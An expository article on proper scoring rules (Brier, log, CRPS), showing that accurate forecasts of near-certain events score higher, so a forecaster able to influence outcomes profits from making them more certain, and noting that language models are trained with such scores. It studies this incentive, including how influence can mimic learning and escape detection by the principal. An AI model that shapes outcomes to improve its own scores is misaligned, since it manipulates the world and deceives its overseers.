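# Why proper scoring rules reward extreme true outcomes, and how that can lead a forecaster to influence the outcome

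## What a proper scoring rule does, and the assumption behind it

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into points for the forecaster. It is proper if the forecaster earns the most points, on average, by stating the true probability. Meteorologists devised such rules to grade weather forecasts, and economists, psychologists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers later adopted them. A less discussed property of these rules is that even a perfectly accurate forecaster earns more, on average, from events that are nearly certain than from toss-ups. This difference depends on which questions the forecaster happens to get, unless the forecaster can affect the event. In that case, the forecaster gains by making the outcome more certain, and may gain even if the forecast becomes somewhat less accurate as a result.

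### Paying for an honest number

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow is 70% likely. The principal, meaning the person or body that asks for the forecast and pays for it, cannot inspect that belief. The principal sees only the number the forecaster states and, a day later, whether it rained, so the payment can depend only on those two things. The principal must choose a payment rule under which the forecaster does best by saying 70%.

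Paying a forecaster one dollar per reported percentage point if it rains, and nothing if it stays dry, rewards a report of 100% whenever the forecaster thinks rain is possible. Here r is the reported probability and q is the true probability, meaning the probability of rain given everything the forecaster knows, including any effect of the forecaster's own report and actions. The forecaster receives 100r dollars with probability q, so the average payment is 100qr dollars, which increases with r for any q above zero. If q is 70%, the honest report of 70% earns $49 on average and a report of 100% earns $70. A forecaster who thinks rain is only 1% likely also earns the most on average by reporting 100%.

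Suppose the scheme also pays for dry days, so that a forecaster who reports a probability r of rain receives 100r dollars if it rains and 100(1 − r) dollars if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the average payment they expect, in hundreds of dollars, is qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)r. This is highest at r = 1 when q is above one half, and at r = 0 when q is below one half. A forecaster who believes 70% therefore expects 70 dollars on average from reporting 100%, but only 58 from reporting 70%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss this scheme as the linear score and acknowledge its intuitive appeal. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) warns of the same incentive to exaggerate in forecasts of when something will happen. Wilson, in a guide to verifying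 weather forecasts, classes nearly all flat yes-or-no forecasts as hedges, though they can look bold, because the forecaster seldom believes that the chance really is 0 or 100%.

What the principal needs is a rule whose average payment peaks at r = q. Let S(r, 1) be the score if the event happens and S(r, 0) the score if it does not. The expected score of a report r is

q × S(r, 1) + (1 − q) × S(r, 0).

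The rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected score than r = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The difference matters because a flat fee is proper but gives the forecaster no reason to be careful. A rule that awards one point whenever the outcome the forecaster rated likelier happens is also proper but not strictly proper. With a 70% chance of rain, reports of 51%, 70% and 99% all earn 0.7 points on average, so the rule gives the forecaster no reason to report 70% rather than any other number above 50%.

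The Brier score is strictly proper. It is minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A report of 0.7 scores −0.09 if it rains and −0.49 if it stays dry. In general the expected score is

−q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r².

Differentiating the expected score with respect to r, with q held fixed, gives 2q(1 − r) − 2(1 − q)r, which simplifies to 2(q − r). This is positive when r is below q and negative when r is above it, so the expected score rises until r = q and then falls. The only best report is therefore the true probability, q.

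On a single day, the liar may well score higher than the honest forecaster. But over ten days like this one, seven of them wet, a forecaster who always says 100% scores 0 on each wet day and −1 on each dry day, for a total of −3. The honest forecaster, who says 70%, loses 0.09 on each wet day and 0.49 on each dry day, for a total of −2.1. A proper rule guarantees only that honesty scores best on average, so it motivates only a forecaster who cares about the average.

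The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Its expected value is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r), and the derivative with respect to r is (q − r) / (r(1 − r)), which again changes sign only at r = q. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score, whose worst possible value is −1. A forecaster who says 100% and sees a dry day gets a log score of minus infinity. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, while the Brier score depends on the whole forecast.

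The table below shows the averages when the true probability is 70%. The last column shows the first scheme above, which pays the stated probability if it rains.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected log score | Expected payment, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.693 | 35 |
| 60% | −0.22 | −0.632 | 42 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.611 | 49 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −0.639 | 56 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.765 | 63 |
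| 100% | −0.30 | minus infinity | 70 |

Both proper rules peak at 70%, but gently. A report ten percentage points off costs only 0.01 of a Brier point.

### Where the rules came from and who uses them

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where the grading of forecasts had been contentious for decades. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their grade than to analyse the weather, so they resorted to "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a grading scheme that would not push forecasters in any undesirable direction, and thought that probability forecasts made one possible. His original score is a penalty, so lower is better. It adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which makes it twice as large as a score that counts "rain" alone. On ten actual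 forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the penalty averaged 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another could at best have said 30% every time, for a penalty of 0.42. Brier wrote that a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he tried to beat the score by using only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in a 1952 paper, and Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of properness to the same paper. Winkler and Murphy apparently introduced the term in 1968. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the concept.

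McCarthy (1981) looked back on that paper in a letter to Martin Shubik at Yale. The first problem was how to pay a weatherman, based on the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, so that he would reveal what he actually believed. The second was how to also get him to run, at his own cost, exactly the experiments that the principal would run if the costs and the decision were the principal's own. The solution was to sell the weatherman the business whose profits depend on the weather, and to add a fair side bet at the odds that held before any experiment.

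McCarthy's paper also used convex functions to describe all proper rules for a finite set of outcomes. L. J. Savage developed this description in 1971 as part of a theory of subjective probability. By then the rules had spread beyond meteorology. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) describes the work of the 1960s and 1970s as treating the score as a reward system for getting human experts to express their judgements as probabilities.

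Meteorologists still use proper rules to compare forecasting systems, often an extension of the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. Among public forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel. Statisticians use the log score whenever they fit a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that give the observed data the highest probability.

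The largest use of proper scoring rules by volume is probably in training language models. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy loss. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text, so it is the log score with the sign reversed, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

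Small, sensible-looking changes can make a proper scoring rule improper. Meteorologists often convert a forecaster's average score into a skill score, which measures the improvement over a reference forecast such as the local climate record. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though for the Brier score the gain from hedging approaches zero as the number of forecasts grows. A similar problem arose in medical statistics with forecasts of survival times, where some patients leave a study before their outcome is known. A 2022 analysis cited by Waghmare and Ziegel found that two scores adapted for such cases, one of them a version of the Brier score, are improper.

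### The event has to be out of reach

The proof that honest reporting maximizes the expected score assumes that q stays fixed while r varies. In the rain example, this means the chance of rain stays at 70% whatever the forecaster reports.

Suppose the principal adds a one-point bonus to the Brier score whenever it rains. The bonus raises the expected score of every report by q, the probability of rain, so if q is 70%, the best report is still 70%, and the rule remains strictly proper. In general, the principal can add any bonus that depends only on the outcome without changing which report is best. Now suppose the forecaster can seed clouds and raise the chance of rain from 70% to 90%. The bonus alone would then add 0.2 points to the forecaster's expected score. A proper rule makes the honest report best for any given q, but the forecaster may still prefer one q to another, even under the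 plain Brier score.

McCarthy's scheme has the same feature. A weatherman who has bought a business that depends on the weather has reason to want good weather, and the scheme is safe only because he can't influence the weather. The fourth assumption of McCarthy's 1956 paper, quoted by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, is that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. Most later work makes some version of this assumption, but usually less explicitly.

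The assumption is almost exactly right for tomorrow's rain, which may be why a field that developed around weather forecasts could give it little attention for so long. It is much less safe for a traffic forecast, because drivers who hear of a jam may choose another road. McCarthy was also right to include the principal, who usually wants the forecast in order to act on it. The assumption can fail in four ways: the forecaster may act on the event directly, the published forecast may change how people behave, the forecast may influence a decision that affects the event, or the forecast may be about whether the forecaster's own answer to a question is correct. In the last case, the forecaster chooses the event as well as the probability.

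## Why accurate forecasts of near-certain events score higher

A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads gets a Brier score of −0.25 whichever side comes up. A forecaster who gives rain a 99% chance, when that is the true probability, scores −0.0001 on the 99% of days when it rains and about −0.98 on the rest, for an average of −0.0099. Both forecasts are the best possible, so the difference in average score comes from the shape of the scoring rule rather than from skill. Every strictly proper rule produces some version of this difference.

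### One line for each report

If a forecaster reports a 70% chance of rain, the expected Brier score depends on the true probability of rain, q. The expected score is −0.49 if rain is impossible (q = 0) and −0.09 if rain is certain (q = 1). For values of q in between, it is a weighted average of those two numbers, so a graph of expected score against q is a straight line. Every possible report has its own line. The line for a report of 50% is level at −0.25, and the line for 90% rises steeply from −0.81 at q = 0 to −0.01 at q = 1.

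At each true probability, the forecaster does best by choosing the report whose line is highest there. Under a proper rule, the line for 70% is highest at a true probability of 70%, the line for 90% is highest at 90%, and so on. The highest points at each probability form a curve, G, where G(q) is the expected score of an accurate report when the true probability is q. For the Brier score, G is 0 at a true probability of 0%, falls to −0.25 at 50%, and rises back to 0 at 100%. Each report's line touches G at that report's own probability and lies below it everywhere else.

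A curve made in this way, as the maximum of straight lines, never bends downwards, because moving to the right only takes the forecaster from one line to a steeper one. Such a curve is convex, meaning that a straight segment joining any two of its points never passes below it. Border uses this fact in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* to prove half of the main theorem on scoring rules.

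The theorem holds that a scoring rule is proper exactly when some convex function G generates it. Gneiting and Raftery write the yes-or-no case as

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r),

where G′(r) is the slope of G at r. (The theorem sets aside some rules with infinite scores, but it allows a score of minus infinity for a forecaster who gave no chance to what happened.) Weighting the two scores by q and 1 − q gives the expected score of a report r:

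G(r) + G′(r)(q − r).

This is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches G at r.

The theorem also lets a principal construct a proper scoring rule from the tangent lines of any convex curve. For example, the curve G(q) = q² − q has slope 2q − 1. Putting these into the two formulas gives S(r, 1) = −(1 − r)² and S(r, 0) = −r², which is the Brier score. The curve √(q² + (1 − q)²) gives the spherical score, which came from psychology. Its highest expected score rises from 0.707 for a toss-up to 1 for a certainty.

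According to Border, McCarthy stated more or less this theorem in 1956 without a proof. In the 1981 letter to Shubik, McCarthy recalled that Gleason had found an error affecting the case of just two possible weathers. McCarthy said he had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what was at issue. Hendrickson and Buehler published a full proof in 1971. Savage's version appeared the same year, and he described one of its formulas as "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version that covers any kind of outcome, with a one-paragraph proof.

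### What the event contributes and what the forecaster contributes

An accurate report earns G(q). An inaccurate report r earns less, and the shortfall is the vertical gap at q between the curve and the line for r. Calling this gap the inaccuracy penalty, D(q, r), gives

expected score = G(q) − D(q, r).

For the Brier score, the expected score from the previous section simplifies to −q(1 − q) − (q − r)². So G(q) is −q(1 − q), minus the variance of the outcome, and D(q, r) is (q − r)², the squared error in the report. If the true probability is 70% and the forecaster says 90%, then G is −0.21, D is 0.04, and the expected score is −0.25.

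For the log score, G(q) is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). This is minus the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero for a certain outcome and largest for a toss-up. The penalty is

D(q, r) = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)),

which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence from r to q. Waghmare and Ziegel use the words "entropy" and "divergence" for the corresponding parts of any proper rule, not just the log score. Because they treat scores as penalties, their entropy is G with the sign reversed.

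The table shows the best possible score for events of increasing certainty. Both rules treat "rain" and "no rain" alike, so the values for 30%, 10% and 1% are the same as those for 70%, 90% and 99%.

| True probability | Best attainable Brier score | Best attainable log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.09 | −0.325 |
| 99% | −0.0099 | −0.056 |

Moving from 50% to 70% adds 0.04 to the Brier score, while moving from 70% to 90% adds 0.12.

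The Brier score gives the same penalty, 0.16, for forecasting 50% when the true probability is 90% as for forecasting 90% when the true probability is 50%. The log score penalizes the overconfident forecast more, at 0.511 compared with 0.368 for the cautious one. Savage showed that, for yes-or-no events, only a penalty proportional to the squared error can be symmetric in this way.

If the forecaster cannot influence the event, G(q) is fixed before the forecast, and the usual argument for honest reporting is that it makes D zero.

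### When a wrong forecast beats a right one

Suppose one forecaster says 75% for an event whose true probability is 95%. Under the Brier score, an accurate forecast would have an expected score of −0.0475, and the 20-point error lowers this by 0.04, to −0.0875. A second forecaster, who correctly says 50% for a fair coin, has an expected score of −0.25. The first forecaster's expected loss is only about a third of the second's, despite the error.

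In general, a report r′ about an event with true probability q′ has a higher expected score than an accurate report about an event with true probability q when

D(q′, r′) < G(q′) − G(q).

The left side is the score lost through the error, and the right side is the score gained from the extra certainty. The right side is therefore the largest loss from inaccuracy that a forecaster would accept to face the more certain event.

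The condition is very easy to meet when the comparison is with a fair coin. Under the Brier score, the right side becomes (q′ − 0.5)², so a report beats a perfect forecast of the coin whenever it is closer to the event's true probability than 50% is. For an event with a true probability of 95%, every report above 50% qualifies, including 100%. Even a report of 51% has an expected score of −0.241, compared with −0.25 for the coin. The log score penalizes overconfidence more harshly, but nearly the same range of reports qualifies, from just above 50% to about 99.9999%.

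When both events are fairly certain, the expected scores are closer, and the choice of rule can determine which forecaster expects the higher score. Suppose one forecaster accurately gives 90% to a 90% event, while another gives 75% to an event whose true probability is 95%. Under the Brier score, the accurate forecaster expects −0.09 and the inaccurate one expects −0.0875, which is slightly higher. Under the log score, the accurate forecaster has the higher expected score, at −0.325 compared with −0.343.

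### Why a strictly proper rule must reward certainty

No scoring rule can keep the incentive for honesty and also give accurate forecasters the same score for every event. A simple thought experiment shows why.

A box holds two bent coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. A forecaster who doesn't know which coin it is should say 50%, and expects a Brier score of −0.25. A forecaster who examines the coin first will say 90% or 10%, and expects −0.09 in either case.

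Under a proper rule, examining the coin can't lower the expected score, because a forecaster who has looked could still say 50% every time and do as well on average as one who hasn't. Under a strictly proper rule, examining the coin raises the expected score, because saying 50% about a coin that lands heads 90% of the time earns less on average than saying 90%. So the average of G(0.1) and G(0.9) is greater than G(0.5).

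The same argument works for any two different probabilities, mixed in any proportions. G at the mixture is always lower than the same mixture of the two values of G, so G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward with no straight stretches. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general proof in two lines. The converse also holds, so a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when its G is strictly convex. If G is strictly convex, the line that touches its graph at r touches it nowhere else, so reporting r has a lower expected score than reporting accurately whenever the true probability is not r.

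G has straight stretches under the proper but not strictly proper rules from the previous section. For the rule that awards one point whenever the likelier outcome happens, G(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q, so its graph is a V with a low point of 0.5 at the toss-up. Every report above 50% shares the line along the right arm. But the expected score is still twice as high for a certainty as for a toss-up, so giving up strictness doesn't automatically remove the reward for certainty. Removing it entirely requires a level G. The lines that touch G are then level too, so every report between 0 and 100% earns the same score, and the principal is back to paying a flat fee.

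A bonus for rain doesn't remove the advantage of certainty either. It adds a straight line to G, which tilts the curve but leaves it strictly convex. The tilt can make one end lower than the middle, so that only certain rain, or only certain dry weather, is worth more than an uncertain event. But a strictly convex curve lies below the straight segment joining its two ends, so at least one of the two certain outcomes is always worth more than any uncertain event.

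Another natural fix is to pay the forecaster the difference between the actual score and the score that an accurate forecaster would expect at the stated probability r. For the Brier score, this means adding r(1 − r) to the payment as an allowance for the question's difficulty. An honest forecaster then expects exactly zero on every event, so near-certain events no longer score higher. But the forecaster can now gain by misreporting. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 60% expects a Brier score of −0.22 and an allowance of 0.24, for a total of 0.02. This is the best available report, and in general the best report is halfway between the true probability and 50%. Because the allowance depends on the report, the forecaster gains by making the question look harder than it is.

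So if the score depends only on the report and the outcome, no strictly proper rule can give accurate forecasts the same expected score however certain the outcome is. The argument does not rule this out for schemes that use other information, such as how other forecasters did on the same event.

The box of coins also shows why a principal would want G to be convex. The increase in expected score from −0.25 to −0.09 rewards the forecaster for examining the coin, and the title of McCarthy's 1956 paper, "Measures of the value of information", reflects this purpose. But a score based only on the report and the outcome doesn't depend on where the certainty came from, so a forecaster who bends the coin gets the same expected score as one who discovers that it is bent.

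### Extreme truths and extreme reports

Proper scoring rules reward accurate forecasts when the true probability is near 0 or 1, but they penalize extreme forecasts that don't match the true probability. If the chance of rain is 70%, reporting 99% instead of 70% lowers the expected Brier score from −0.21 to −0.294 and the expected log score from −0.611 to −1.389. If the chance of rain rises to 99% and the forecaster reports 99%, the expected Brier score rises to −0.0099. A forecaster who can't affect the weather therefore has no reason to exaggerate.

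Exaggeration does help forecasters in many tournaments, because of how the organizers award prizes. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that payments based directly on proper scores are rare outside experimental laboratories. Most real forecasting programmes rank participants and reward only those at the top. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

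In one example, two forecasters compete for a single prize. One believes an event is 80% likely, and the other believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the forecaster who says 80% gets the better score only if the event fails to happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports something above 90%, she gets the better score whenever the event happens, so her estimated chance of winning rises to 80%. She accepts a lower expected score because her goal is now to win the prize.

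Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this kind of contest in 2007, with two forecasters who cared partly about their score and partly about coming first. The more a forecaster's reward depended on rank, the less incentive the proper score gave them to report their true beliefs. Those who optimized for rank typically wanted to report more extreme probabilities than they believed. Some real contestants do optimize for rank. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games, told the organizers that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

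Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, without randomness, can always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. A fixed rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same results. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning depends on how their proper score compares with the average score of the others.

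A contest with one prize makes a proper scoring rule improper, because a forecaster who wants to finish first no longer tries to maximize their average score. This incentive is separate from the higher scores that proper rules give accurate forecasts of near-certain events. The contestants' chances of winning add up to 100% whether the event is a toss-up or nearly certain, so the contest itself does not reward certainty. Exaggerated forecasts in a tournament are therefore not evidence that proper scores themselves encourage exaggeration, or that the forecasters would gain from making events more certain.

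### Comparing scores from different questions

Even when nobody can influence the outcomes, the G term causes a practical problem because it makes a forecaster's average score depend partly on which questions they answered. Border's example is the weatherman played by Steve Martin in the film *L.A. Story*, who could forecast days ahead because the weather in Los Angeles is always perfect.

Suppose it rains on 2% of days in a desert town, and the local forecaster says 2% every day without looking at any data. The forecaster's average Brier score is −0.0196. In another town, it rains on half of all days. A skilled forecaster there correctly gives an 80% chance of rain on half the days and a 20% chance on the other half, but averages −0.16, about eight times as bad.

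Allan Murphy published a way of separating these effects in 1973. It groups together all the forecasts that gave the same probability, and splits the average Brier score into three parts. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, meaning the share of occasions on which the event happened. Resolution measures how far the frequency of the event in each group differs from the base rate. Reliability, despite its name, measures an error: the squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in each group. With higher scores better,

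average score = resolution − uncertainty − reliability.

Resolution minus uncertainty is the average of G over the groups, and reliability is the average of D. In the desert, uncertainty is 0.0196, and resolution and reliability are both zero. In the rainier town, uncertainty is 0.25 and resolution is 0.09. The score of 0.42 that Brier calculated for always saying 30% also consists entirely of uncertainty, but his scale doubles the values used here.

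Gneiting and Raftery advise that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Where they don't, meteorologists usually turn to skill scores, calculated as

(forecaster's score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score).

With the base rate as the reference, the desert forecaster gets a skill score of 0 and the forecaster in the rainier town gets 0.36, which correctly ranks them by skill.

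Skill scores are improper because they divide the forecaster's error by the reference forecast's error, which depends on the outcome. The effect can be large when there are few forecasts. Suppose the reference forecast is 30%, the forecaster believes that rain is 70% likely, and the skill score covers a single day. The reference's error is large if it rains and small if it stays dry, so the forecaster's own error counts for much more if the day is dry. The forecaster's best report is therefore 30%, which scores exactly 0, while the honest report of 70% has an expected score of −0.76.

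Forecasting tournaments have an additional problem, because participants often choose their questions. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a mean Brier score can make people look more or less expert depending on which events they choose to forecast. It addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty together, on the same scale.

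Comparisons between people and AI systems now depend heavily on corrections of this kind. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of economic, financial and conflict data. It estimates each question's difficulty and adjusts forecasters' scores accordingly. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, reports that when the benchmark changed its main metric in March 2026, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier penalty of 0.086 and the best language-model systems had 0.103. Before any adjustment, the expected penalties of two perfect forecasters would differ by 0.016 if one forecast events with a 90% chance and the other forecast events with a 92% chance, which is almost as large as the gap between superforecasters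 and the best systems.

The comparison depends heavily on the adjustment because the two groups answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the superforecasters answered a fixed set in mid-2024, while the AI systems have been answering new ones since. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it is right that the comparison is partly an extrapolation. If the adjustment is wrong about how hard the newer questions are, the error will look like a difference in forecasting skill.

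The new metric, the Brier Index, is one minus the square root of the Brier penalty, written as a percentage. Kučinskas and colleagues call it strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but properness concerns expected scores, and taking a square root can change which report has the highest expected score. On a single question the index is one minus the size of the error, which is the linear score, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%. This matters little for a leaderboard that averages over hundreds of questions before taking the root, but a forecaster paid according to the index on each question would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

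## What counts as extreme under different rules and questions

A strictly proper rule doesn't always reward both extremes. As the bonus for rain showed, an accurate forecaster may expect a lower score when one of the two outcomes is certain than when the event is a toss-up. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature, unlike a forecast of whether it will rain, isn't a single probability that can be near 0 or 1, so "extreme" needs a different definition.

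### Rules that treat all outcomes alike

*Privacy Games* (2014) notes that most commonly discussed proper scoring rules are symmetric, meaning that swapping the outcome labels leaves the scores unchanged. Under a symmetric rule, the best attainable score, G, is the same for an event with a 20% chance as for one with an 80% chance. Since 50% is halfway between them and G is convex, G can't be higher at 50% than at 20%. Noarov (2020) gives this one-line proof in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*. If the rule is also strictly proper, G keeps rising as the probability moves from 50% to either 0% or 100%. A forecaster facing a toss-up can then gain as much by making the event less likely as by making it more likely.

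With three or more outcomes, G is still highest at a certainty, meaning a distribution that gives one outcome probability 1. Every distribution is a mixture of certainties, and G is convex, so its value at any distribution can't exceed its highest value at a certainty. If the rule treats all outcomes symmetrically, G is equally high at every certainty and lowest at the even distribution.

Between those points, the probability of the likeliest outcome is a poor guide to the best expected score. Suppose tomorrow may be dry, rainy or snowy, with a one-third chance of each. On Brier's original scale, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for all the outcomes, an accurate forecast has an expected score of −0.667. If snow is ruled out and the other two have a 50% chance each, the best expected score rises to −0.5. If the chance of dry weather then rises to 55% and rain and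 snow share the remaining 45% equally, the best expected score falls to −0.596, even though the likeliest outcome is now more probable. The log score ranks these cases in the same order.

### Rules that reward only one direction

Any convex curve generates a proper rule, including one that slopes upward all the way. Take G(q) = q², whose slope is 2q. The two formulas that turn a curve into a rule give

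S(r, 1) = r² + (1 − r) × 2r = 2r − r² and S(r, 0) = r² − r × 2r = −r².

The expected score of a report r is then q(2r − r²) − (1 − q)r² = 2qr − r², which equals

q² − (q − r)².

The second term is zero when r = q and negative otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. It has the same inaccuracy penalty as the Brier score, but the best attainable score is 0 for an impossible event, 0.25 for a toss-up and 1 for a certain event. A forecaster who turns a toss-up into a certainty gains 0.75, and one who makes the event impossible loses 0.25. Under the Brier score, either change would gain 0.25.

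The two rules differ by exactly one point when the event happens and not at all when it doesn't, so the q² rule is the Brier score with the one-point bonus for rain. A smaller bonus only moves the low point of G, which is at a probability of (1 − b)/2 for a bonus of b points. A bonus of 0.4, for example, puts it at 30%, and below that the forecaster still gains by making the event less likely.

A principal can get the same effect by paying for improvement over a fixed reference forecast, c. The reference's Brier score depends only on the outcome, so subtracting it keeps the rule strictly proper (dividing by it, as skill scores do, would not). An accurate forecaster's expected score is then (q − c)², the squared distance between the true probability and the reference. A reference of 50% rewards movement toward 0% and toward 100% equally, while a reference of 0% gives the q² rule.

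No finite bonus makes the log score one-sided, because the slope of its G falls to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. A one-point bonus moves the low point from 50% to about 27%, and a five-point bonus moves it to about 0.7%. If an event is less likely than that, the forecaster can still raise their expected score by preventing it.

Robert Winkler described strictly proper asymmetric rules for yes-or-no events in 1994. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) extends them to quantities on a scale. A principal who wants the event to happen can use a one-sided rule to avoid rewarding sabotage. Researchers have trained language models with rules of this kind.

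### Quantities on a scale

A forecaster of tomorrow's temperature reports a whole distribution. The log score is then the logarithm of the forecast's density, meaning the height of the forecast curve at the temperature that occurs. If the forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s, the score is

−0.5 ln(2πs²) − (the gap between the temperature and the forecast's mean)² / (2s²).

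When the forecast is accurate, the squared gap averages s², so the last term averages −0.5. Writing σ for the true standard deviation, the best attainable log score is

−0.5 ln(2πσ²) − 0.5 = −0.5 ln(2πeσ²).

The expected score depends only on the spread, not the mean, so a heatwave is worth no more than an equally predictable mild day. Halving the spread adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the expected score. Someone paid to forecast the temperature of an office would therefore gain by taking over the thermostat and holding it steady, at any setting.

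Meteorologists often prefer the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores for forecasts that the temperature will be at or below each possible threshold. For an accurate forecast of a normally distributed quantity, the expected score is −σ/√π, or about −0.564σ, which follows from a formula in Bolin and Wallin (2019), *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*.

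| True standard deviation | Best attainable log score | Best attainable CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.81 | −2.26 |
| 2 | −2.11 | −1.13 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | −0.73 | −0.28 |

As with yes-or-no events, a wrong forecast of a predictable quantity can score better than a right forecast of an unpredictable one. A forecaster who gets the mean right but reports a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is 1 expects a log score of −1.74 and a CRPS of −0.66. Both are well above what an accurate forecaster expects when the true standard deviation is 4.

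Under the log score, each halving of the spread adds the same 0.693 however narrow the distribution already is, and there is no highest possible score. Under CRPS, narrowing the spread from 4 to 2 adds four times as much as narrowing it from 1 to 0.5, and the score can't rise above zero. A forecaster scored by CRPS therefore has most to gain on questions where the distribution is widest. Such questions can also dominate an average. When Bolin and Wallin examined pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out roughly the 20 segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS penalty. They propose a rescaled CRPS whose response to small errors doesn't depend on the spread, but it still gives better scores to narrower distributions. They point out that a score that didn't depend on scale at all would have to ignore how sharp a forecast is.

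The term "narrowly spread" is exact only for distributions of the same shape. Suppose a takeover bid is equally likely to succeed, leaving a share price within ten cents of $100, or to fail, leaving it within ten cents of $50, with every price inside those two ranges equally likely. The best expected log score is about 0.92, much better than the −1.42 for a bell curve with a standard deviation of one dollar, because the possible prices cover only 40 cents in total. The best expected CRPS is about −12.5, much worse than the bell curve's −0.56, because the two ranges are so far apart. A forecaster who could choose between these situations for a higher score would choose the takeover bid under the log score and the bell curve under CRPS.

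### The same curve pays for learning

A forecaster who bends a coin expects the same score as one who discovers that it is bent, and the same is true for other events. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and a test would move the forecaster's belief to 20% or 80% with equal probability. Running the test raises the expected Brier score from −0.25 to −0.16, so the forecaster will run it if doing so means giving up less than 0.09 points. Raising the event's true probability from 50% to 80% also improves the expected score by 0.09.

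Unlike influence, a test doesn't change the forecaster's expected belief. Before the test, they are equally likely to end up at 20% or 80%, which averages to the 50% they started with. The same is true of any test, since a forecaster who expected to end up at 60% on average should already believe 60%. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*, accordingly write the gain from learning as the average of G over the possible later beliefs, minus G at the average of those beliefs. Influence changes the average, because an event pushed from 50% to 80% happens four times in five instead of one time in two.

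A principal who sees one report of 80% and one outcome can't tell which of these took place. Over many questions with a known base rate of 50%, a forecaster who always raised the probabilities would be detectable, because too many of the events would happen. But a forecaster who raised the probability of half the events to 80% and lowered the probability of the other half to 20% would leave the base rate at 50%. The reports, outcomes and scores would then follow the same pattern as those of a forecaster who only ran tests.

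Tilting the curve changes the payment for influence but not the payment for learning. Under the q² rule, the test leads to a best score of 0.04 or 0.64. These average 0.34, and the starting value is 0.25, so the test is still worth 0.09. But pushing the event up to 80% now gains 0.39, and pushing it down to 20% loses 0.21. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) notes that, in general, a payment that depends only on the outcome cancels out of the gain from learning.

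So the principal can choose which direction of influence to reward, but can't make both unprofitable. The gains from the two pushes, 0.39 and −0.21, must average 0.09, the value of the test, because the pushes lead to the same two points on the curve as the test. At least one of the pushes must therefore gain 0.09 or more.

The tilt also has a drawback when payments must stay within a fixed range. Brier scores run from −1 to 0, while scores under the q² rule run from −1 to 1. To fit a range of the same width, the principal would have to halve the q² scores, and the test would then earn only 0.045.

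### Shaping the curve to reward effort

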